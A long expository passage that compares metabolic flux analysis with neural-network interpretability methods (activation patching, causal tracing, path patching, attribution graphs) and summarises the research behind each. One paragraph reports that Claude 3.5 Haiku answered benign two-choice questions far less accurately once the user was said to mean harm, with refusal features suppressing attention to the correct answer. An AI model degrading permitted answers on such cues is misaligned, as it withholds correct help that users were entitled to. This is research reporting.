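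The heavy-water correction also failed, giving an exchange fraction of 150%, which is impossible for a single hydrogen atom. Some of the extra deuterium may have entered after extraction, since flavin enzymes were still present in the extracts. Some also reached NADPH through sugars that had picked it up from water, so the experiment did not measure direct exchange alone. Even with an accurate exchange fraction x, the correction would magnify measurement errors, by a factor of ten at x = 0.9.

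### Mixed compartments and mixed cells

Mammalian cells keep separate pools of many metabolites in the mitochondria and the cytosol, but standard extraction mixes them. Even if a model includes both compartments, it can only be fitted to measurements of the mixture.

Wijaya, Ulmer and colleagues (2021), in *Compartment-specific metabolome labeling enables the identification of subcellular fluxes*, tested how merging data from two compartments affects flux estimates in CHO cells. They fitted a model to separate labeling data for each compartment, then merged the data and fitted the same model again. The fit to the merged data passed the chi-square test, with a value of 140 against a limit of 154. But seven of the eight fluxes through enzymes that work in both compartments changed significantly. The estimated flux through malic enzyme in the cytosol, a major source of NADPH in these cells,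 fell by about 30%.

The merged data fit well, but the fitted amounts of some metabolites in each compartment were far from the measured ones. With merged data, the share of each metabolite in the cytosol was an extra unknown that the software could adjust to match the labels. The fitted share was 10% for malate, compared with a measured 83%, and more than 99% for citrate, compared with a measured 49%. Fluxes through reactions that occur in only one compartment mostly stayed about the same, and so did the cell's total energy production. A second set of cultures gave similar results.

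These comparisons assume the separated measurements are correct, which they may not be. Even with those measurements, some fluxes remained uncertain, partly because oxaloacetate was too difficult to measure. But the example shows that a chi-square test cannot reliably detect this kind of error when the model has unknowns whose fitted values can compensate for it.

Differences between cells cause a similar problem. If half the cells send none of their sugar through a pathway and half send 60%, a researcher may estimate 30%, which is a fair average but describes no cell in the culture. When molecules join, the estimate may not match the average. In the earlier example, a product is made from two copies of a piece, and a fraction a of the pieces carries a heavy atom. If a is 0.1 in half the cells and 0.5 in the other half, and each half makes the same amount of product, 34% of the product is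 M+1. Fitting one value to the whole culture gives a = 0.22 (or 0.78, which predicts the same M+1 fraction), but the true average is 0.3.

Old stored material dilutes labels much as old lactate does. Wijaya and colleagues estimated that about 15% of the glucose 6-phosphate in their cells was exchanging with glycogen, the cell's stored sugar. A model without that exchange would have to attribute the unlabelled carbon to something else.

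### When a larger network helps

Most flux models cover a few dozen reactions of central metabolism and leave out thousands of others. Including them can make the fluxes less certain, because more reactions allow more ways to explain the same labels. Gopalakrishnan and Maranas found that some flux ranges widened when they moved to a genome-scale model of *E. coli*, which covers the reactions that the bacterium's genes make possible.

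Backman and colleagues found mostly the opposite with BayFlux. Across 27 reactions that appeared in both a 63-reaction model and a genome-scale model of *E. coli*, the standard deviation of a flux divided by its mean averaged 0.359 in the small model and 0.302 in the large one. Three fluxes were less certain in the large model, including the flux through pyruvate kinase, which makes pyruvate at the end of glycolysis. Backman and colleagues suggest that the labels already constrain central metabolism well, and that the extra reactions mainly add demands for molecules such as NADPH, which constrain it further.

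A larger model can make a flux more or less certain because it adds equations as well as routes. Suppose two routes share a flux of 100. Without labeling data, the first route could carry anything from 0 to 100. Adding a balance for NADPH can narrow this range to a single value. If the first route is the only source of NADPH and makes two molecules per unit of flux, and the cell needs 60, the route must carry 30. Adding another possible source of NADPH widens the range to 0 to 30. The effect on a real flux depends on whether the added equations or the added routes affect it more.

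How uncertain a flux appears also depends on the measure used. A range covers every value that fits, while a Bayesian distribution also reflects how many combinations of the other fluxes go with each value. If two routes share 100 units and all splits are equally likely, the flux through the first has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 29. Adding a third route to the model without new data, with all three-way splits equally likely, lowers the mean to 33 and the standard deviation to 24. The range is still 0 to 100, but the standard deviation divided by the mean rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

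Narrower distributions are not necessarily more accurate either. Backman and colleagues found that the estimated flux through glutamate dehydrogenase was near zero in the small model but clearly different from zero in the large one, so at least one estimate must be misleading. The small model may lack important reactions, but the large one has more reactions and atom maps that could be wrong. Backman and colleagues propose testing which model better predicts the effects of deleting genes, and estimate that a firm answer would take about 100 deletions.

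### Testing models on a tracer they have not seen

Researchers often build a model by trial and error, adding or removing reactions until it passes the chi-square test, as they did with the TKTL1 pathway. Sundqvist, Grankvist and colleagues (2022) argue in *Validation-based model selection for 13C metabolic flux analysis with uncertain measurement errors* that this procedure depends too much on the assumed size of the measurement errors.

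Researchers usually estimate measurement errors from the spread between repeated samples, which can be as small as 0.001. But repeats do not reveal a bias that affects every sample, such as an instrument that undercounts rare forms of a molecule or a culture that is not quite at steady state. If the assumed errors are too small, even the right model fails to fit the data. The researcher then has to either increase the assumed errors arbitrarily or add reactions that may not exist.

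Suppose a simple model has an SSR of 400, a more complex one has 150, and the limit for both is about 60, so both fail. Doubling the assumed errors, with the same measurements, divides each SSR by four, giving 100 and 37.5, so only the complex model passes. Tripling the original errors instead gives 44 and 17, so both models pass, and a researcher who prefers the simplest acceptable model would choose the simple one.

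Sundqvist and colleagues instead set aside the data from one tracer, fit each model to the rest, and choose the model that predicts the set-aside labels with the smallest error. Multiplying all the assumed measurement errors by the same number changes every model's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. An unnecessarily complex model gains no automatic advantage, because it is judged on data that weren't used to fit it.

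They tested this on simulated data from four tracers, comparing seven models of the citric acid cycle numbered from simplest to most complex. Model 4 had generated the data. Choosing the simplest model that passed the chi-square test gave model 1 when the assumed errors were ten times too large and model 2 when they were three times too large. With the correct errors, it gave models 2 and 4 about equally often. Choosing the model that best predicted the fourth tracer's data gave model 4 in 60 to 70% of trials, whatever errors they assumed. With model 2, some 95% confidence intervals for the fluxes lay several standard deviations from the true value.

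The advantage was less clear in real cells. Sundqvist and colleagues grew human breast cells with labelled glucose or labelled glutamine. For every assumed error, choosing by prediction gave model 6, which includes pyruvate carboxylase, an enzyme that breast tissue is known to use. Choosing the simplest model that passed gave model 4 with large assumed errors and no model with smaller ones. But choosing the model that passed by the widest margin also gave model 6, as did a standard statistical score that penalises complexity. The data supported including pyruvate carboxylase but hardly determined its flux, which had a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.98.

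The method also needs a suitable tracer to set aside. If it labels the molecules too much like the other tracers do, every model will predict its data well. If it is too different, the remaining data may not determine the predictions. Sundqvist and colleagues recommend first calculating the uncertainty of the predictions and checking that the new tracer's EMU basis vectors are independent of those already used. Error estimates that are too small for some measurements and too large for others can still lead to the wrong model, because they change how much each measurement counts.

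Comparing models by their predictions can only identify the best of the models that someone has proposed. If they all lack the same important reaction, the chosen model will lack it too. Sundqvist and colleagues therefore recommend testing the chosen model on a third set of data that was not used to fit or choose it.

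## Neural network interventions that work like tracers

In a carbon-13 experiment, researchers mark a nutrient, let it enter the cell at a known point, measure where the label ends up, and infer the fluxes. Many experiments on neural networks have the same four parts. Researchers change an activation in a way designed to let them infer, from the downstream effects, the path those effects took.

### Swapping in an activation from another run

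The basic method is activation patching. Researchers run the network on one input and save its activations. Then they run it on a second input, but replace one activation with the saved one and let the later layers compute as usual. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying the output of one MLP block from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run raises the score for "Paris" and lowers the score for "Rome", that output carried information about which landmark the prompt named. Repeating the test for every layer and position shows where this information affects the answer.

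The swap can reveal only processing that differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so a block that handles only English grammar gives the same output in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing. Swapping from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where the network represents the language. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the experiment can detect, as the choice of tracer does in metabolic flux analysis.

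Researchers often measure the difference between the scores for the two answers, as a fraction of the gap between the two runs:

recovered fraction = (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched)

If the score for Paris minus the score for Rome is −4 in the Colosseum run, +4 in the Louvre run and −2 after the patch, the recovered fraction is 2/8, or 25%.

Effects that add up as scores may not add up as probabilities. Suppose only two answers are possible, they start with equal scores, and two patches each raise the score difference by 2, or by 4 together. Either patch alone raises the probability of the favoured answer from 50% to 88%, but both together raise it only to 98%. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends score differences, partly because measuring probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer.

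### Why a swap resembles a label more than a deletion does

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or its value on another input. The first two resemble deleting an enzyme. If the answer gets worse, the component mattered, but the ablation doesn't show whether it handled the language, the grammar or the landmark. The rest of the network may also compensate, as the *Corynebacterium glutamicum* mutants did when they lost an enzyme.

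A swapped-in activation carries content that researchers can recognise in the output. If the Colosseum run ends in "Paris", information specific to the Louvre must have travelled there from the patched location. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports a second argument for swapping activations, that replacing them with zeros or averages can push the network into states no real input would produce.

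A swapped activation is only partly like an isotopic label, because it has to change the computation to have a visible effect, whereas heavy carbon leaves the fluxes almost unchanged.

The swap works best when the expected answer is one that neither input would give. Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers. They suppose that the network adds x and y, stores the sum at some location, then adds z. To test this, they run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the activation at that location with its value from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the location holds x + y, the network should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, whereas the two inputs alone would give 6 and 15. Setting the stored sum to zero would give 3, which would show that the location matters but would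 be weaker evidence about what it holds.

Even this test can be ambiguous for a single pair of inputs. Each number in the second input is 3 higher than in the first, so the output would also be 12 if the location held x + z or y + z. Fully labelled glucose has the same problem. Taking the replacement from a run on 2, 4 and 7 would distinguish the three possibilities, which would give 9, 11 and 12. Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs, which rules out such coincidences. In practice, researchers test many pairs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the network gives the predicted output.

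The activation vector at one location usually holds several kinds of information, so swapping all of it can change more than the intended variable. Researchers can instead swap only its components along certain directions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds these directions by training a rotation of the vector while keeping the network's weights fixed. The rotation is trained so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates gives the outputs that a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

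Testing whether an intervention produces a predicted answer is much stricter than testing whether it changes the answer at all. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) describes swaps in a language model that also processes images. Each swap replaced the activation at one token, which the researchers hypothesised would replace an intermediate result. None of the 384 swaps produced the predicted answer, although 13 changed the answer. Researchers who counted every change would have found a small effect, but these changes do not show that the intermediate result moved with the activation.

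The effect of an intervention also depends on which output researchers measure. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies a model that reasons in writing and mentions several candidate answers on the way. In an exploratory test, researchers took the activation from just before the model mentioned one candidate and inserted it where the model was about to mention another. The model mentioned the swapped-in candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, against 0.3% without the swap.

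### Restoring one activation in a damaged run

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that starts by damaging the input. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to look for the place where a language model recalls facts. They ran the model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle":

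1. In the clean run, they saved every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one clean activation.

Here the marked content is the clean information about the subject. The researchers insert it at one layer and position and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

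The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs there recovered 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

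We should not add up the effects of restoring successive layers, because restoring layer 15 and restoring layer 16 put back much of the same information at two stages. Adding them would be like adding the fluxes through two consecutive steps of a pathway and concluding that twice as much material passed through.

Later work made the conclusion less general. When Zhang and Nanda swapped in another subject, such as a different landmark, instead of adding noise, the sharp peak in the middle MLP layers mostly disappeared. The peak with noise was two to five times higher. They suspect that noise partly breaks the network's normal processing. For some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacement gave the sharper peak. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention blocks contribute more than MLP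 blocks at the last subject token. Researchers have since moved further from the idea of a single compact site, as the title of *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) indicates.

### Following one path at a time

Ordinary patching affects everything downstream. If component A affects the output both directly and through component B, patching A measures the two effects together. Path patching lets the new value reach only chosen components.

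The small network from the first section shows the difference. Its first layer adds twice what it receives and its second adds three times what it receives, so it turned 1 into 12. On an input of 2, the first layer would add 4 instead of 2. If we patch this 4 into the run on 1, the second layer receives 5 and adds 15, and the output rises by 8 to 20. If only the second layer receives the new value, the output is 18, so the path through both layers accounts for 6 of the increase and the path that skips the second layer accounts for the other 2.

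*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced a procedure for doing this with attention heads in the language model GPT-2 small. The researchers patch one head, the sender, and freeze every other head at its original value. They then record the resulting value at another component, the receiver. In a final run on the original input, they insert only that recorded value at the receiver. Freezing the other heads removes paths that go through them between the sender and receiver. Paths through MLP blocks remain because the procedure recalculates those blocks, so even a "direct" effect may pass through several components.

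Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. They write the network's calculation as if each path had its own copy of the input. The small network above becomes

output = 6·x₃ + 3·x₂ + 2·x₁ + x₀

where all four x's are normally the same number. A hypothesis states which paths matter. To test it, the researchers keep the original input on those paths, put a different input on all the others, and check how much the output changes.

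In a standard explanation of how language models continue a repeated phrase, one attention head records which token came before each position, and a later induction head uses that record to find what followed the current token last time. In a test on a two-layer network without MLP blocks, the paths in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the effect of two induction heads, on a scale where 100% means matching the original network's loss (its prediction error) on every example. Adding paths through other first-layer heads, while dropping some information from earlier tokens, raised this to 48.6%. The standard explanation had identified real components but left out much of the information they used.

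### Blocking a connection

Attention knockout blocks information instead of marking it. Researchers choose two positions in the text and, in certain layers, set the attention score for the connection between them to minus infinity. This makes the connection's weight zero, so no information moves directly between the two positions in those layers. The researchers then measure how much worse the prediction gets.

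Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked connections between positions in a prompt. They took the idea partly from genetics, where researchers disable genes to find out what they do. They tested about 1,200 factual prompts in each of two models, blocking the connection in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 and five of GPT-J. Stopping the last position from receiving information from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking information from the rest of the prompt at earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45%. Geva and colleagues concluded that the last position receives information about the question first, then information about the subject.

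Causal tracing shows where restoring information brings the answer back, while knockout identifies the connections the information has to cross. The two methods can check each other, as in an experiment by Khan, P and Shaik (2026) in *Deneb-Vritra*. Their 421-million-parameter model chooses among options that each have a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, the model often chose by name rather than by description.

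A version of the model with further training did so on 66.9% of 320 questions. The model computes each option's score at a marker token. Blocking the connection from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 cut the rate to 16.2%. When the names were in their proper places, the same block barely changed accuracy, from 90.3% to 90.0%. Patching gave a matching result. Restoring the markers' original activations undid the effect of the swapped names from layer 16 onwards. Because one method blocks a connection and the other supplies content, their agreement is better evidence for the route than either result alone.

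Khan and colleagues also trained versions to ignore misleading names, and these followed the name much less often. But when the researchers blocked the connections to the descriptions instead, these versions followed the name 56 to 58% of the time. The route from the name was still there, but the description had been outweighing it.

### When routes have definite shares

Two very small networks show when patching can divide an effect between routes. In both, an input x goes to two components:

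a = x and b = 2x

The first network adds the routes, with y = 3a + b, and the second multiplies them, with y = a·b. We run each with x = 1 and patch in values from a run with x = 3, where a = 3 and b = 6:

| Patched values | Additive network | Multiplicative network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 |
| a only | 11 (+6) | 6 (+4) |
| b only | 9 (+4) | 6 (+4) |
| Both | 15 (+10) | 18 (+16) |

In the additive network, the separate effects sum to the joint effect. The route through a accounts for 60% of the change and the route through b for 40%. The order and direction of patching do not affect these shares. If we start with x = 3 and patch in values from x = 1, the output falls by 6 when we patch a, by 4 when we patch b, and by 10 when we patch both.

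In the multiplicative network, the separate effects sum to 8, but the joint effect is 16. The other 8 appears only when both values change. Whichever of a and b we patch first adds 4, and the other then adds 12. Averaging the two orders credits each with 8, but another rule could divide the 16 differently. No division is uniquely correct, even though we know every number in the network exactly.

The effects also depend on the direction of patching. Starting from x = 3, patching in either value from x = 1 lowers the output from 18 to 6, a fall of 12. The separate effects now sum to 24, more than the total change of 16. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an extreme case in which a component responds only if two signals are both present. Restoring either signal alone in a damaged run does nothing, whereas damaging either one in a clean run removes the response. If either signal is enough, the pattern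 reverses. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining both directions of patching when searching for circuits.

Metabolism also involves multiplication when two labelled pieces join, but this affects only the labelling. The fluxes into a metabolite still add up, so each route supplies a definite share of the material regardless of the label.

Transformers both add and multiply, since their blocks add to the residual stream but compute what they add nonlinearly. The multiplication matters less for very small changes. If x rises from 1 to 1.01 in the multiplicative network, patching a adds 0.02, patching b adds 0.02, and patching both adds 0.0402, so the separate effects account for all but 0.5% of the joint effect. *Transformer Field Theory* reports similar behaviour in GPT-2-style models. The effects of two small changes at one location added up with an error mostly below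 20%, and larger changes interacted more. But a small change to an activation only shows how sensitive the output is near one input. A swap between two prompts makes the full change from Rome to Paris, which may lie well outside that range.

### Tracing a belief through a language model

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used swaps to follow a multi-step computation. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the model must say what the second character believes their container holds. Each experiment used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly.

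Prakash and colleagues proposed that a model answering "coffee" first carries a pointer to the end of the prompt, something like "the second drink", and later uses it to fetch the word. Alternatively, the model might carry the word itself. To test this, they took the last-token activation from another story and swapped it into the original. The other story had different drinks and introduced the characters in the opposite order, and its answer was tea, the first drink. The swap should change the model's answer from coffee to tea if the activation carries the word, but to beer, the first drink in the original story, if it carries the pointer. Beer is not the correct answer to either prompt.

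Both predictions held, but at different layers. Swaps at layers 34 to 52 consistently gave beer, and swaps after layer 56 gave tea. The model therefore seems to retrieve the word between layers 52 and 56. An ablation could have shown that the last token mattered in all these layers, but not that its content changed from a position to a word.

Working backwards, the researchers found information about the order of the characters and containers at the tokens that named them in layers 20 to 34, and at the drink words in layers 33 to 38. The model apparently makes two copies of this information, one stored with the drink and one used later to find it. Changing the order information at its source changes both copies, so they still match and the answer stays the same. The same swap changed the answer only when the researchers held the drink words' activations fixed. A swap with no effect therefore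 does not prove that the network ignores the information.

Another set of stories included a sentence about whether one character could see what the other did. Changing the activations for that sentence from "cannot see" to "can see" altered the answer when the change was made in layers 10 to 23. Changing only the activations for the later question and answer tokens altered it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither change altered the answer alone, but both together did. This is a more extreme version of the multiplicative toy network, because the whole effect depends on two values matching.

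The evidence for the steps is strong in these stories because several different swaps gave the specific answers the proposed algorithm predicted. Prakash and colleagues also report results for two other models and another set of stories. But the main stories follow fixed templates with only two characters, and the researchers could not determine exactly what information the model retrieves when one character sees another. The experiments also left out the questions the model gets wrong, and it may use other methods on those.

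*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a related test in models that process images and text. Some questions required the model to go from one concept to a second and then to the answer, for instance from a country to its capital. Changing the components linked to the first concept could redirect the answer, and changing those linked to both concepts did so more often. If the first change had fully replaced the second concept, and all the information had passed through that concept, changing both should have worked no better than changing the first alone. So either the first change was incomplete or some of the original information took another route.

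### What corresponds to what

| Flux analysis | Nearest counterpart in a network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Tracer | An activation from an input that implies a different answer | It changes the computation |
| Atom map | A proposed algorithm matched to activations | Researchers have to test it as they go |
| Labelling pattern | Changes in the output or later activations | Their size depends on the scale of measurement |
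| Flux | The effect carried by a path | Effects need not add up |
| Steady state | None | Each activation is computed once |
| Cell population | A set of prompts | Researchers can examine each prompt separately |

The weights specify every operation exactly, but they are limited as a counterpart to the atom map because they do not show which activation represents a drink or where that information goes next. Biochemists usually have the atom map before they start, whereas Prakash and colleagues had to propose their pointers and use the same experiments to test and trace them.

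Flux has no good counterpart in neural networks, because a network can copy information to several places and still keep the original, whereas a carbon atom is in only one molecule at a time. The information about order in the stories was in at least two places at once. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much internal features contribute to an output, assign numbers to such connections, but they have no equivalent of the conservation of carbon.

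A neural network also has no steady state to wait for. A forward pass, one run from input to output, computes each activation once, in a fixed order, so researchers can't measure too early, as they can with labelled lactate. Within one pass, information does not flow back from later layers to earlier ones, so nothing corresponds to exchange flux. The layers are more like a time course. The change from beer to tea between layers 52 and 56 shows when the word arrives, much as a series of samples shows when a label reaches a metabolite.

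Averaging effects over prompts, like averaging over the cells in a culture, can hide a mixture of groups that use different paths. Suppose that of 100 prompts, 80 use only one path and 20 use only another, and each path has an effect of 10 on the prompts that use it. The average effects are 8 and 2, the same as if every prompt used both paths with effects of 8 and 2. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel, so a path that matters on every prompt can have an average effect of zero.

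Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a hypothesis can fit well on average and still fail badly on a few inputs, possibly because the network uses a different mechanism for them. They recommend studying those inputs separately. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a way to find them. The researchers took 512 prompts that a model had answered correctly, swapped activations between pairs of them, and drew a graph linking the prompts whose activations were interchangeable under the proposed algorithm. Prompts outside the well-connected groups may need a different explanation. Sorting a cell culture this way would require separating the cells first, but here the researchers only had to keep the individual results.

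## Attribution graphs and the missing conservation law

A flux map assigns a rate to every reaction in the model at once, whereas a patching experiment tests one change at a time. The closest equivalent for a neural network is an attribution graph. Each graph covers one input, and its weighted edges estimate how much each internal feature contributed to later features and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which Lindsey and colleagues used to find the "Texas" step in the Dallas example.

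### Replacing the MLP blocks

Because MLP blocks are nonlinear and their neurons often lack a single meaning, researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to predict a block's output from its input. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, write its calculation as two steps, here with simpler symbols:

a = f(E·x + b)

ŷ = D·a + c

The vector x is the block's input, a lists the activations of the transcoder's features, and ŷ is the predicted output. Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. The function f sets low values to zero. Training also penalises active features, so only a small fraction are active on any token, and many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas.

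Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer but contributes to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. This makes the graphs shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder merged into features at layer 1. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features alternately strengthening each other, which the shorter one could not show. Merging steps here may therefore hide something the network really does, unlike in an EMU model, where merging leaves the predicted labelling unchanged.

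Two nonlinear steps remain outside the MLP blocks. The attention weights depend on the text, and the network divides each vector by a measure of its size. Ameisen and colleagues run the prompt once, record the attention weights and the divisors, and hold them at those values. They also add back the difference between each true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. The resulting "local replacement model" has exactly the same activations and output as the original network on that prompt.

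### Adding up one feature's inputs

After this freezing, the calculation between one feature and the next consists only of multiplying by fixed numbers and adding. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is therefore

edge = activation of s × fixed weight from s to t

Suppose a "Dallas" feature adds the vector (2, 1) to the residual stream per unit of activation, and attention carries half of that, (1, 0.5), to a later position. A "Texas" feature there multiplies the two numbers by 3 and −2 and adds the results. The fixed weight is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × (−2) = 2. If the Dallas feature's activation is 1.5, the edge is 1.5 × 2 = 3.

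The Texas feature has other inputs too. With invented numbers, its full balance might be

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| "State" feature | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| "City" feature | 1.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.9 |
| Constant (bias) | | | −0.4 |
| Total input | | | 4.0 |

The error nodes represent the parts of earlier MLP outputs that the transcoder failed to predict. The total of 4.0 is exactly the input to the feature's function f. Every feature in the graph has such a balance, and so does the score of each candidate next token.

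Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes but also loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand, as with "Texas".

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its rough size, which combined to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the tens digit. This fits the graph well. But suppressing the features for the final 9 in 59 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

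### What the graph leaves out

Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it omits the role of the induction heads, which attend to that word because it followed "Aunt". Older methods could find this role.

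Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. In a question about when the Second World War ended, the model chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to features at the letter B but did not show how the model identified B as the right option.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied the missing step in a related case. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but only 48.1% after they added a sentence saying that the user meant harm. They found that features for harm and refusal acted together to reduce attention to the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. An attention score multiplies a vector from one position, the query, by a vector from another, the key, so the effect depends on pairs of features, while an ordinary attribution graph has edges only between single features.

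Error nodes leave another gap. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced backwards ends when it reaches one. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a scrambled request for malware, which it refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not determine what triggered the refusal.

The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Lindsey and colleagues found "can't answer" features that a familiar name suppresses. To explain a fabricated answer, researchers need to know why those features were off, and they have to choose which of millions of inactive features to examine.

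### How well the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues first tested their replacement model without the frozen attention or the error corrections. With their largest transcoder, which had 10 million features, the replacement for a small 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of cases. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which made the test harder than one on average text.

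The corrected version's perfect match is not evidence for the graph, because the error nodes supply whatever the graph fails to explain. A flux model could likewise reproduce any labelling data if it had an unexplained inflow at every metabolite, set to whatever value made the data fit. The share of the explanation that depends on error nodes is more informative. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, compared with 37% when each layer had a separate transcoder.

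Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by perturbing features in the original network. Across 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and compared the changes in later features with the graph's predictions. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects had the same order from smallest to largest. In a broader test, they made the same changes in the original network and the local replacement model. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew with each layer, especially in the size of the effects. The graphs are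 therefore better evidence about nearby steps than about long chains.

Some of this agreement is uninformative. The researchers kept attention frozen during the perturbations, so a feature's direct effect on another passes through the same fixed weights they used to draw the edge. Ameisen and colleagues describe such effects as "nearly forced to be confirmed". If the graph has a chain from A to B to C, the informative test is whether changing A also changes C. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's final answer, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

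The tests in the case studies were also coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once, often had to push them well below zero to alter the answer, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Such tests can confirm that a group of features matters in the expected direction, but not that the numbers on its edges are right.

### A replication on a known mechanism

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, tests circuit tracing on a task that researchers already partly understood. GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that together raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower the scores of years before it.

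Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features, which reached 59% token accuracy. Using the graph, Goodfire found several relevant features that respond just before large numbers, without the many hand-designed experiments of the original study. But the feature with the strongest edge to the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another contributed only when the starting year was 11. A third, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

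Goodfire selected the features with a single prompt and measured each one's effect on the output separately. Using more prompts might remove some of the irrelevant features, and features that look odd alone might make sense in combination. The transcoder may also split the computation differently from the neurons. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the sums always balance

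In the table above, the Texas feature has an input of 4.0, and its activation is also 4.0 if this is above the threshold. Suppose its weights are 0.8 to a "say Austin" feature and 1.1 to another feature. Its outgoing edges are then 3.2 and 4.4, which add up to 7.6. Adding a third outgoing edge would not reduce the other two. In contrast, if a metabolite formed at a rate of 4.0, reactions could not consume it at a rate of 7.6 at steady state.

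The balance therefore applies only to each node's inputs. It holds because the researchers made every step linear and counted whatever was left over as error, so no measurement could violate it. With a cell's carbon balance, by contrast, if cells seem to release more carbon than they take up, either a measurement is wrong or the model is missing a source of carbon.

Contributions can also cancel. If one path adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, the score is the same as if neither path existed, although both edges are large. Carbon atoms cannot cancel each other, even when opposite fluxes leave no net conversion.

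### A message that neither signal carries

Information can also be in two signals jointly without being in either one. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, use an example based on exclusive-or, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The message M is a random bit. Another part of the system produces an unrelated random bit, Z. The receiver gets "M xor Z" from one sender and Z from the other:

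| M | Z | Signal 1 (M xor Z) | Signal 2 (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Signal 1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message is, so it carries 0 bits of information about M. The same is true of signal 2. Together the two signals determine M completely, so the pair carries 1 bit. By contrast, if three connections each carry a copy of M, each carries 1 bit, but the three together still carry only 1.

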